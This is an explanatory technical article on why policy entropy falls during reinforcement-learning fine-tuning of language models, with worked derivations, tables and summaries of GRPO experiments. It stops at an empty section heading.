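# Policy Entropy Collapse in the Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of Language Models

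## What are policy entropy and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning?

Policy entropy collapse is a rapid loss of randomness in a language model's word choices during reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned higher rewards. Developers use it to fine-tune, or further adjust, language models that have already learned from a large body of text. A common version uses problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. In that setting, the model's output often goes from fairly varied to nearly deterministic within a few hundred updates. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a major obstacle to further gains, because a model that keeps writing almost the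 same response has little new to learn from.

The fall in entropy may also limit how far training can change a model. This kind of reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model itself produces. A rare strategy, one that the model gives a very low probability at the start, has to appear in a sample before a reward can strengthen it directly. If the samples grow more alike during training, that may never happen. The severity of the problem depends on how the updates work and on what entropy measures.

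### How a model samples text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

If only three tokens have a non-negligible probability at some position, and their logits are 2.64, 1.61 and 0, the exponentials are about 14, 5 and 1. These sum to 20, so the probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The sampler draws one token at random with these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network computes a new distribution for the next position. Users can sharpen or flatten the distribution by dividing all logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 would change the probabilities to roughly 0.88, 0.11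 and 0.005, while a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions available in a given situation. Here the policy is the language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters.

### Rollouts, rewards and advantages

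Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts from a base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. In each round, the model writes several complete responses, called rollouts, to each prompt in a batch. Cui and colleagues used 512 prompts per round with eight rollouts each, for a total of 4,096 responses. A program checks the final answers, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens from the better rollouts become more probable. The model learns only from its own responses and the marks they receive, without any worked solutions.

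The adjustment follows the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, A_t\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model wrote before it. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled token more probable. The advantage $A_t$ is how much better the rollout did than expected, and it sets the sign and size of the step. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled tokens, and a negative one lowers it.

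"Better than expected" needs a baseline. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) set out in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, gets its baseline from a learned estimate of future reward. For language models that usually means training a second network about as large as the first. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed the second network and compared several rollouts of the same prompt with one another. Their method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

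$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Shao and colleagues got their rewards from a second model trained to grade answers. RLVR replaces that model with a checker. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule, which assigns a reward of 1 if the response matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

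In a group of eight rollouts with one success, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. The success therefore gets an advantage of $0.875 / 0.331 \approx +2.65$, and each of the seven failures gets $-0.125 / 0.331 \approx -0.38$. (Software that divides the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight gives +2.47 and −0.35.) GRPO with a single reward per response assigns the same advantage to every token of that response, so even the tokens of a mistake that the successful rollout later corrected get +2.65.

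*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the softmax to show how one gradient step affects a single token choice. The sampled token's logit moves in proportion to $A(1 - p)$, where $p$ is its own probability, and every other token's logit moves in proportion to $-A$ times that token's probability. If the successful rollout contained the 0.25 token from the example above, the changes in the three logits would be in the ratio −1.85, +1.98 and −0.13. If the same token had appeared in one of the failures, they would be +0.26, −0.28 and +0.02. This calculation assumes that each logit can move freely. In a real network, all positions share the same parameters, so a step taken for one token also shifts probabilities elsewhere.

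*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to the unusual outcome in a group. The values for groups of eight are as follows.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each incorrect rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
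| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

In the first and last rows, the reward gives no gradient. When all eight rewards are equal, each equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Each advantage is then zero, and so is each term in the policy gradient. Cui and colleagues drop such prompts from the batch. *ExTra* (2026) proposes a way to learn from very hard prompts because GRPO has nothing to reinforce in a group without a correct response.

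A model may be able to solve a problem even when every response in a group is wrong. If each response has a 2% chance of being correct, about 85% of groups of eight contain no correct response. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ sampled responses solves. If each response to a problem is correct with probability $p$, the expected pass@k for that problem is $1 - (1-p)^k$. For a 2% chance, this is 15% at $k = 8$ and 73% at $k = 64$. Pass@k can be much higher than average accuracy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, sampled 64 responses per problem from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. On average, 10% of the responses were correct, but pass@64 was 60%.

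### Limits on the size of an update

Generating rollouts takes a lot of computation, so training programs often take several gradient steps on the same batch. Jin and colleagues write that the program usually splits the batch into mini-batches and updates the parameters once for each. Every update after the first is off-policy, meaning that the rollouts came from a slightly older version of the model than the one being updated.

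To correct for the mismatch, PPO and GRPO multiply each advantage by the probability ratio

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

which is the sampled token's probability now, divided by its probability at the time of sampling. If the program takes a single step per batch, the ratio is always 1.

Clipping sets a token's gradient to zero once its ratio rises above $1 + \epsilon$ with a positive advantage, or falls below $1 - \epsilon$ with a negative one. A token whose ratio has moved in the unwanted direction keeps its gradient. With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, a rewarded token that had probability 0.05 at sampling loses its gradient above 0.06, whereas one that began at 0.70 keeps it up to 0.84. This asymmetry is one reason clipping thresholds affect entropy. Schulman and colleagues adopted clipping because repeated steps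 on the same data often damaged the policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82 and the version with no limit averaged −0.39. This result helps explain why clipping was adopted, but those policies were very small networks, so it is limited evidence about what language models need.

A KL penalty discourages the model from drifting far over the course of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. GRPO in its original form subtracts from its objective a multiple of the divergence between the current model and a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. Shao and colleagues gave this term a weight of 0.04. The KL penalty that Schulman and colleagues tested in PPO instead measures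 distance from the policy just before the update. Many later experiments leave out the penalty on distance from the reference model. Cui and colleagues set its weight to zero by default, and both Jin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues omit it, so nothing in those runs explicitly ties the model to its starting point.

### Token entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a draw from a distribution is. For the next-token distribution at position $t$,

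$$H_t = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The three-token distribution from above gives

$$0.70 \times 0.357 + 0.25 \times 1.386 + 0.05 \times 2.996 \approx 0.746 \text{ nats}$$

The exponential of the entropy can be read as an effective number of options, so an entropy of 0.746 nats corresponds to $e^{0.746} \approx 2.1$ equally likely tokens. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain, 1.10 nats when three tokens are equally likely, and at most 11.5 nats for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

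*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) notes that entropy is a property of the distribution at a position, not of the token sampled there. The same word can appear twice in one response, once at low entropy, where almost nothing else was possible, and once at high entropy, where it was one of many candidates.

Policy entropy is the average of $H_t$ over the positions in sampled responses. Cui and colleagues average over the tokens of each response and then over a batch of training prompts, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) uses the same definition. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in this average to near zero.

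An agent learns only about the actions it tries, so a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one action stops collecting evidence about the others. Reinforcement-learning researchers have therefore long treated low entropy as a sign that exploration is ending. To counter this, the PPO objective can include an entropy bonus, which Schulman and colleagues add "to ensure sufficient exploration", citing work that goes back to 1992.

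Low entropy is not a defect in itself, though, because a model that has found a sound line of reasoning should be fairly sure of its next word. *ExTra* examined 600 unfinished solutions to hard problems and found that, among solutions to the same problem, those with lower average token entropy were more likely to end in a correct answer. The correlation was weak (−0.229), but stronger than for any of the 20 other measures it compared.

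### The entropy of a whole response

An average per token says little about how many different responses a model can still write. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the entropy of the whole response is the expected sum of the token entropies along the way:

$$H(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H_t\right]$$

*SCOPE-RL* (2025) states this equivalence and then uses mean token entropy as a practical proxy during training. The proxy leaves out response length, so it can be near zero even when many responses are possible. In one of the runs by Jin and colleagues, policy entropy ended at about 0.018 nats per token. Over a response of 1,000 tokens (their runs allowed up to 4,096), that adds up to about 18 nats, as much uncertainty as a uniform choice among some 66 million responses.

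The responses are far from equally likely, and the same 18 nats can be spread across the positions in different ways. If the entropy were spread evenly over all 1,000 positions, with two possible tokens at each, the leading token would have a probability of about 99.7%. The most likely response would then come up in roughly 7% of samples, and a typical sample would differ from it at two or three positions. Alternatively, 24 positions could each have the 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 distribution while the other 976 were fully determined. The most likely response would then come up about once in 5,000 samples.

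Real models look more like the second case. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined a model before reinforcement learning and found that a small fraction of tokens, such as "To", "Once" and "Then", had high entropy and guided the reasoning. Most tokens just filled out sentences and had much lower entropy.

Much of the remaining variety may be only wording. Two responses count as different if one begins a step with "Then" and the other with "Next", even if the mathematics is identical. Some researchers therefore measure semantic entropy, the spread over meanings instead of over strings of tokens, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses semantic entropy and token entropy for separate purposes. If each response counts as an instance of one strategy, the entropy over strategies can never exceed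 the entropy over responses, but it can be far smaller. A model with 18 nats per response could be using a single method and varying only the phrasing. Average token entropy can also barely register a large difference in method, because an even choice between two entirely different methods contributes just 0.69 nats, which adds less than 0.001 nats per token over 1,000 tokens.

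## How fast does entropy fall, and in which training runs?

Under standard GRPO settings, policy entropy usually falls fastest at the start of training and then declines slowly toward zero. Researchers had noticed before 2025 that responses grow more alike under reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method that rewards the kinds of response people prefer. In RLVR, entropy can fall very steeply, but how fast and how far it falls depends on the number of updates per batch, the training data and the task. In some runs it rises instead.

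### A survey of 11 base models

Cui and colleagues tracked entropy in 11 openly available base models from four families during reinforcement learning on math and programming problems. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, three Mistral models, two Llama models and one DeepSeek model specialized in mathematics. Because the families differ in what they can solve before reinforcement learning, the researchers matched the difficulty of the training problems to each family. This kept the runs stable, but it also means that the 11 models did not all train on the same data. The researchers did nothing to hold entropy up. They used no entropy bonus or KL penalty, and they set clipping at the usual 0.2 in both directions.

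In all of these experiments, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling to near zero. The researchers expressed each run's entropy loss and performance gain as a percentage of that run's total, then averaged the 11 runs, each 2,400 gradient steps long. The later rows and the last column of the table are calculated from their figures for steps 200 and 800.

| Gradient steps | Share of entropy loss | Share of performance gain | Entropy loss per 100 steps |
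|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 | 73% | 76% | 36.5% |
| 201 to 800 | 21% | about 17% | 3.5% |
| 801 to 2,400 | 6% | under 7% | 0.4% |

The rate of entropy loss falls roughly tenfold from each row to the next, a sharper slowdown than simple exponential decay would give. If the runs had kept completing 73% of the remaining loss every 200 steps, only about 0.5% of the total loss would have remained at step 800, but 6% did.

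Each round of sampling used 512 prompts, which the optimizer processed in batches of 256, so a round supplied at least two gradient steps. The first 200 gradient steps therefore cover at most 100 rounds.

The percentages compare each run with its own total, so they show when the entropy disappeared but not how much there was at the start. An average over 11 models can also hide large differences between them. Most of the performance gain occurs at almost the same time as the entropy loss, which led Cui and colleagues to argue that performance levels off because entropy runs out. The survey only covers models up to 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how steeply entropy falls in much larger ones.

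### Updates per batch

Jin and colleagues give absolute entropy values for a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they trained with GRPO on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 math problems. Each round used 16 responses to each of 256 prompts, or 4,096 in total, as many as in the survey by Cui and colleagues. Before training, the model's entropy averaged 0.366 nats per token on responses to 1,000 randomly chosen training prompts. Jin and colleagues then varied only the number of parameter updates per batch of responses. The accuracy column shows the average over five math benchmarks, with 64 responses sampled per problem.

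| Updates per batch | Final entropy (nats per token) | Fall from 0.366 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.366 | none | 20.4% |
| 1 | 0.118 | 68% | 44.1% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 94% | 44.8% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 95% | 45.0% |

If every position offered a choice between two tokens and had the same entropy, 0.366 nats would correspond to probabilities of about 88% and 12%, 0.118 nats to 97.5% and 2.5%, and 0.018 nats to 99.7% and 0.3%.

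Even with one update per batch, and so no off-policy updates, entropy fell by two thirds, to 0.118 nats. Whether that counts as "near zero" depends partly on the threshold, but entropy clearly fell to near zero in the runs with two and four updates per batch.

The reason extra updates have this effect is less clear. A program that makes four updates per batch takes four times as many gradient steps, and the learning rate in these runs was not reduced to compensate. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of older rollouts from the effect of more training. More training is a plausible explanation, because when Jin and colleagues changed the clipping limits so that entropy rose during training, additional updates made it rise faster. Extra updates seem to speed up whatever change in entropy is already under way.

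The extra updates also raised the reward on the training problems, but they improved average accuracy on the test problems by less than one percentage point.

Jin and colleagues repeated part of the work with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. The base version tended to write endless repetitions, which slowed training and made it unstable. More updates per batch again meant lower entropy, so the effect is less likely to be peculiar to Qwen models. This matters because many experiments in this field use Qwen.

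### Fewer and more similar training problems

A model that trains on a narrow set of problems sees the same situations repeatedly. Jin and colleagues tested how this affects entropy by training on subsets of their 17,000 problems, with one update per batch in every run. They sorted the problems into 1,000 clusters by how similarly the model represents them internally, and built subsets from only the largest clusters. The smallest subset held 616 problems from nine clusters. For comparison, they drew random subsets of the same sizes, which should be more varied. Final entropy, in nats per token, was as follows.

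| Training problems | From the largest clusters | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 10,001 | 0.114 | 0.118 |
| 5,031 | 0.107 | 0.100 |
| 2,538 | 0.087 | 0.104 |
| 1,246 | 0.086 | 0.090 |
| 616 | 0.024 | 0.029 |

Final entropy was 0.118 with the full set of problems. Reducing the set to 1,246 problems lowered final entropy by only about a quarter. Halving the set again, to 616, lowered it by around 70% from that level.

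Jin and colleagues conclude that diversity plays a critical role. Their evidence is much stronger for the number of problems than for the similarity among them. When subsets of the same size were compared, the clustered one ended with lower entropy at four of the five sizes, but the gap was never more than 0.017 nats, and at 5,031 problems the clustered subset ended with higher entropy. With one final value per subset, differences that small could easily be noise.

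Low entropy did not always go with low accuracy in this experiment. The model trained on the 616 clustered problems had only a fifth of the entropy of the model trained on the full dataset, but its average score on the five math benchmarks was slightly higher (45.1% versus 44.1%). The model trained on 616 random problems scored 41.2%.

In *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared training on only 32 problems in medicine, physics or programming with training on 1,000. They used two Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. Entropy settled at a markedly lower level in the run with 32 problems, which they attribute to rapid overfitting to a few responses. In support of this explanation, a run with 32 problems repeats each one about 31 times as often as a run with 1,000 for the same number of rollouts.

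Accuracy was also lower after training on fewer problems. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 38.5% on the medical tests before training, 49.2% after training on 32 problems, and 56.7% after training on 1,000. In physics, accuracy was only two points lower with the smaller set. These scores alone do not show that the loss of entropy lowered accuracy, because a larger set of problems also contains more to learn.

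Liu and colleagues also mixed 1,000 randomly chosen commonsense questions into the small set. Entropy on the target problems then fell much less, even though the added questions don't teach medicine or physics. It still stayed well below the entropy on the commonsense questions in the same run, so a model can be far more certain in one domain than in another at the same point in training.

Entropy also falls on text unlike the training problems, but by less. Jin and colleagues measured their model's uncertainty about each next token within prompts from two tests, as a ratio to its value before training. The ratio fell and then leveled off on both tests, but it fell further on problems from the math competition AIME 2024 than on prompts from IF-Eval, which tests whether models follow formatting and similar instructions. The Llama model behaved similarly.

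This is rather indirect evidence about what happens outside mathematics, because it concerns the model's certainty about the wording of questions rather than the variety of its answers, and exploration happens in the answers. But it suggests that the sharpening extends beyond the type of problem the model is rewarded for solving.

### Agents that use tools

In the runs described so far, a model reads a problem and writes one response. An agent alternates between writing and using a tool, such as a search engine, and may need many turns before it receives any reward. Verma (2026) reports on two such agents in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*.

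The first was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters that answered questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. Without any entropy control, its entropy fell 63% in 250 steps, from 0.188 to 0.070 nats. Entropy fell by a similar 68% in the math run with one update per batch, though it started about twice as high. The book interpolates the curve between logged points, so this run offers little evidence on whether most of the fall came early.

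Entropy collapsed much faster in a coding agent, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to fix bugs in real software and rewarded only if its change passed the tests. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and the outputs shrank to around four tokens. That is too short for any substantial fix, so the agent's behavior as a whole had broken down. Verma blames the combination of a rare, all-or-nothing reward and updates to all of the model's parameters.

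Entropy collapsed again at around step 20 in a later version of Verma's coding agent, even though that version already had a KL penalty and a restriction on the tokens that lower entropy most. For this run, Verma had enlarged the training set to nearly 300 problems and held the learning rate constant. The next version remained stable to step 146, but it differed in five settings, including a lower learning rate that decayed over time, so it is unclear which changes made it more stable. It also did not learn to solve more of the problems.

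These runs come from one practitioner using a small number of processors, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. They still show why step counts mean little without the other settings. Verma recommends learning rates between 0.0000005 and 0.000001 for the larger model and warns that a rate of 0.00001 can collapse a small model by about step 30. Cui and colleagues used a rate of 0.0000005, and Jin and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.000001.

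### Runs in which entropy stays level or rises

A small change to the clipping rule can make entropy rise instead of fall. Clip-Higher raises the limit on increases in a token's probability from 20% to 28% and leaves the limit on decreases unchanged. A rewarded token that had probability 0.05 at sampling then keeps its gradient up to 0.064 instead of 0.06. With four updates per batch, Jin and colleagues found that this change alone gave a final entropy of 0.539 nats, compared with 0.018 without it. That was almost 50% above the value before training. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that includes Clip-Higher, ended at 0.479. Other interventions can keep entropy roughly level. For example, the same model finished at 0.309 with an entropy bonus that adjusts itself during training.

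A rise in entropy can also cause problems. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO and saw entropy rise sharply between steps 10 and 80. After step 100 it remained high and volatile, while the share of math problems the model solved stopped improving. They define this "entropy explosion" as a state in which the policy is so random that noise swamps the learning signal.

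Wu and colleagues' own run is a milder case than the definition suggests, since its performance plateaued but did not break down. However, the tokens the model was uncertain about changed. At step 20, the high-entropy tokens included many expressions of doubt or reconsideration, such as "wait" and "perhaps". By step 80, formulaic ones such as "so" and "let" had largely replaced them. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of variety in the reasoning while measured entropy was high. Word counts are a crude guide to reasoning, but the result suggests that high average entropy does not prove the model is still exploring usefully.

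Verma describes a more destructive case, one run of the search agent in which a large fixed entropy bonus rewarded randomness so much that the output became incoherent.

All of these increases followed a deliberate change to the training method. The starting model and the source of the rollouts may also matter. Cui and colleagues cite two exceptions to their own pattern, both from 2025. Luo and colleagues, who used different policy models, and Yan and colleagues, who trained on off-policy data, observed entropy patterns unlike those in the survey. Cui and colleagues therefore do not claim that the relationship they found between entropy and performance is universal, and they call for closer study of entropy under other conditions.

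## Why does rewarding correct answers lower entropy?

Rewarding correct answers lowers entropy when the model already gave most of those answers a high probability. The update then moves probability from less likely alternatives to the leading one, which sharpens the distribution. If the rewarded answer was unlikely, the update evens out the distribution and entropy rises. Cui and colleagues cover both cases with one formula, which relates the change in entropy to a covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. They adapted the formula from a 2025 derivation by Jiacai Liu.

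### From logit changes to entropy changes

The derivation considers a policy choosing among several actions in a single state. If the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is a token; if the state is the prompt alone, an action is a whole response. The derivation assumes a tabular softmax policy, in which every action in every state has its own logit that training can change without changing any other. Let $p_i$ be the probability of action $i$ and $z_i$ its logit.

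First, a small change in the probabilities changes the entropy $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ by

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_i (\log p_i + 1)\,\Delta p_i = -\sum_i \log p_i\,\Delta p_i$$

The 1 drops out because the probabilities still sum to one after the update, so their changes sum to zero.

Next, the softmax function determines how the probabilities respond to the logits:

$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\Big(\Delta z_i - \sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j\Big)$$

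An action gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. Raising every logit by the same amount changes nothing.

Substituting the second expression into the first gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\Big(\sum_i p_i \log p_i\,\Delta z_i - \sum_i p_i \log p_i \sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j\Big) = -\mathrm{Cov}(\log p_i,\, \Delta z_i)$$

The bracketed expression is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, so it is the covariance between an action's log-probability and the change in its logit. The averages are weighted by the policy's own probabilities. If actions with above-average log-probability tend to get above-average increases in their logits, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If the update favors the less likely actions, the covariance is negative and entropy rises.

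This first-order result ignores terms that depend on the square of the logit changes. It applies to any small change in the logits of a softmax, whether or not reinforcement learning caused it. To calculate policy entropy from the entropy at each state, Cui and colleagues average over the states that the model visits. They treat the mix of states as fixed, although an update also changes which states the model visits.

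### Two update rules

How the logits move depends on the training algorithm. In the ordinary policy gradient, averaging the logit changes from single samples over many draws from the current policy gives, for each action $a$,

$$\Delta z_a = \eta\, p_a\Big(A_a - \sum_j p_j A_j\Big) = \eta\, p_a A_a$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The last step requires the advantages to average to zero under the policy, an assumption that *CE-GPPO* (2025) states explicitly in its own short derivation. It holds if the advantage measures how much better an action does than the policy's average. The factor $p_a$ is there because a rare action seldom appears in a sample. Even with a large advantage, its logit moves little on average.

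The natural policy gradient, which Kakade introduced in 2001, measures an update's size by how much it changes the policy's output distribution rather than how much it changes the parameters. For a tabular softmax policy, this removes the factor $p_a$ from the logit change, leaving $\Delta z_a = \eta A_a$. A rare action's logit then moves as far as that of a common action with the same advantage.

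Cui and colleagues insert each rule into the covariance formula and obtain two theorems.

| Algorithm | Logit change | First-order entropy change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | $\eta\, p_a A_a$ | $-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log p_a,\; p_a A_a)$ |
| Natural policy gradient | $\eta\, A_a$ | $-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log p_a,\; A_a)$ |

The second theorem implies that entropy falls when the covariance between log-probability and advantage is positive, rises when it is negative, and stays the same when it is zero (*Token-Level Policy Optimization*, 2026).

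Developers rarely use the natural policy gradient on language models because its second-order calculations take a lot of compute. Cui and colleagues still apply the second theorem to algorithms like PPO, arguing that these are also designed to limit how far one update moves the policy. This analogy doesn't prove that the theorem holds for these algorithms.

Both theorems assume small steps and a tabular softmax policy, and they leave out clipping, KL penalties and entropy bonuses. Jin and colleagues point out that they also assume plain gradient descent, which is not the optimizer used in practice. The tabular assumption is the least realistic, because all tokens in a real model share the same parameters. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states that these dependencies make the exact entropy change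 intractable. Wang and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that, at the small learning rates of fine-tuning, the sum of the separate token effects outweighs the interference between them. They also call modeling that interference rigorously an open challenge, so only experiments can show how well the theorems describe real runs.

### A worked example

The three-token distribution from earlier has probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and an entropy of 0.746 nats. The log-probabilities are −0.357, −1.386 and −2.996. Their average, weighted by probability, is always minus the entropy, so here it is −0.746. Subtracting that average from each log-probability gives +0.389, −0.640 and −2.250.

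Suppose only the 0.70 token earns a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0. The expected reward is 0.70, so the mean-centered rewards, which serve as advantages, are +0.30, −0.70 and −0.70. The covariance of log-probability and advantage is

$$0.70(0.389)(0.30) + 0.25(-0.640)(-0.70) + 0.05(-2.250)(-0.70) \approx 0.27$$

Under the natural policy gradient, entropy therefore falls by about $0.27\eta$. If only the token with probability 0.05 earns the reward, the advantages are −0.05, −0.05 and +0.95. The covariance is then about −0.11, and entropy rises by about $0.11\eta$.

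| Only token with a reward | Advantages | Entropy change, natural gradient | Entropy change, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +0.30, −0.70, −0.70 | $-0.27\eta$ | $-0.089\eta$ |
| 0.25 | −0.25, +0.75, −0.25 | $+0.16\eta$ | $+0.076\eta$ |
| 0.05 | −0.05, −0.05, +0.95 | $+0.11\eta$ | $+0.013\eta$ |

Under both the natural and the ordinary gradient, rewarding the most likely token lowers entropy and rewarding the rarest token raises it. The decrease is 2.4 times as large as the increase under the natural gradient, and about 7 times as large under the ordinary gradient. With the ordinary gradient, rewarding a rare token raises entropy only a little on average, because the token is rarely sampled.

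The first-order approximation is accurate here even for a fairly large step. With $\eta = 0.1$, the exact natural-gradient update lowers entropy by 0.028 nats when the 0.70 token gets the reward (the formula gives 0.027) and raises it by 0.012 when the 0.05 token does (the formula gives 0.011).

### Where the effect changes sign

In the example, rewarding the 0.25 token also raised entropy, although a token that comes up a quarter of the time is hardly rare. Wang and colleagues work out exactly where the dividing line falls. They consider a change $\varepsilon$ to the logit of a single token $k$ while all other logits stay put. The covariance formula then reduces to

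$$\Delta H \approx -\varepsilon\, S_k, \qquad S_k = p_k\,(H + \log p_k)$$

The score $S_k$ is positive if $\log p_k > -H$, or equivalently if $p_k > e^{-H}$. Raising a token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above this threshold and increases entropy if it is below. In the example, $e^{-0.746} \approx 0.474$, so only the token with probability 0.70 is above the threshold.

Since $e^{H}$ is the effective number of options, a token counts as likely if its probability exceeds one divided by that number, $e^{-H}$. This threshold varies by position. Where the entropy is 3 nats, the threshold is about 0.05, so rewarding a token with probability 0.06 lowers entropy slightly. Where the entropy is 0.018 nats, the threshold is about 0.98. The most likely token is never below the threshold, because $e^{-H}$ is a weighted geometric mean of all the probabilities and a mean cannot exceed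 the largest value. *BAPO* (2025) separates high from low probabilities at much the same threshold, the exponential of the average log-probability.

Penalizing a token lowers its logit, which reverses the sign of the entropy change. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort the four resulting cases by advantage and token probability and name each one.

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
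|---|---|---|
| In a correct response | Entropy falls ("exploitation") | Entropy rises ("exploration") |
| In an incorrect response | Entropy rises ("error-correction") | Entropy falls ("suppression") |

Suppression is perhaps the least obvious of the four. When a token loses probability, that probability goes to the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities. If training penalizes the 0.05 token in the example, about 74% of what it loses goes to the 0.70 token. Penalizing unusual mistakes therefore concentrates the distribution, just as rewarding the usual answer does.

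### The average effect of a GRPO step

A GRPO step that rewards a token also lowers the other logits, most of all those of the likely tokens. Wang and colleagues show that the entropy change for a sampled token $k$ is then

$$\Delta H \approx -\alpha\Big(S_k - \sum_i p_i S_i\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size times the advantage times the probability ratio. The fixed threshold gives way to a baseline, the average score under the current policy. Rewarding a token lowers entropy only if its score exceeds this baseline.

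The baseline can reverse the effect on entropy for a moderately likely token. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, the entropy is 0.943 nats and the threshold is 0.389. Raising only the logit of the 0.40 token lowers entropy slightly, because its score is +0.011. But that score is below the baseline of +0.053, so a GRPO step that rewards this token raises entropy. The effect of a reward on entropy is therefore clear for the leading token and for rare tokens, but less clear for those in between.

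In the original example, the scores are +0.273, −0.160 and −0.112, and the baseline is +0.145. The next table shows what happens if every sampled token gets the same positive advantage.

| Sampled token | Share of samples | Entropy change when sampled | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 70% | $-0.127\alpha$ | $-0.089\alpha$ |
| 0.25 | 25% | $+0.305\alpha$ | $+0.076\alpha$ |
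| 0.05 | 5% | $+0.258\alpha$ | $+0.013\alpha$ |

The contributions sum to zero because the likely token comes up more often but each of its updates has a smaller effect. Wang and colleagues prove that this holds for any distribution, provided the samples come from the current policy. Rewarding everything the model writes, or penalizing everything, would therefore leave entropy unchanged on average to first order.

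It follows that frequent sampling of likely tokens cannot by itself explain entropy collapse. A steady fall requires advantages that differ between tokens in a particular way, with the higher ones going to tokens with higher scores. Wang and colleagues write this as

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H] \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\Big(A_k,\; S_k - \sum_i p_i S_i\Big)$$

When the advantages average to zero, this equals the quantity in Cui and colleagues' theorem for the ordinary policy gradient, because $S_k$ already contains the factor $p_k$. The two papers derive the same result in different ways.

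Neither version can be computed directly in GRPO, because the advantages of tokens the model did not sample are unknown. Wang and colleagues therefore also derive a version that takes the covariance over all tokens in a training batch. This version can be measured, but it mixes positions with very different distributions.

Xu and colleagues describe collapse as an imbalance in which entropy-decreasing updates outweigh entropy-increasing ones, and Hao and colleagues explain it in similar terms. This explanation is incomplete because entropy could hardly fall otherwise, and it doesn't say why the imbalance arises. The cause must lie in the relationship between the outputs the model is likely to produce and those the checker marks as correct.

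### Why advantage goes with probability

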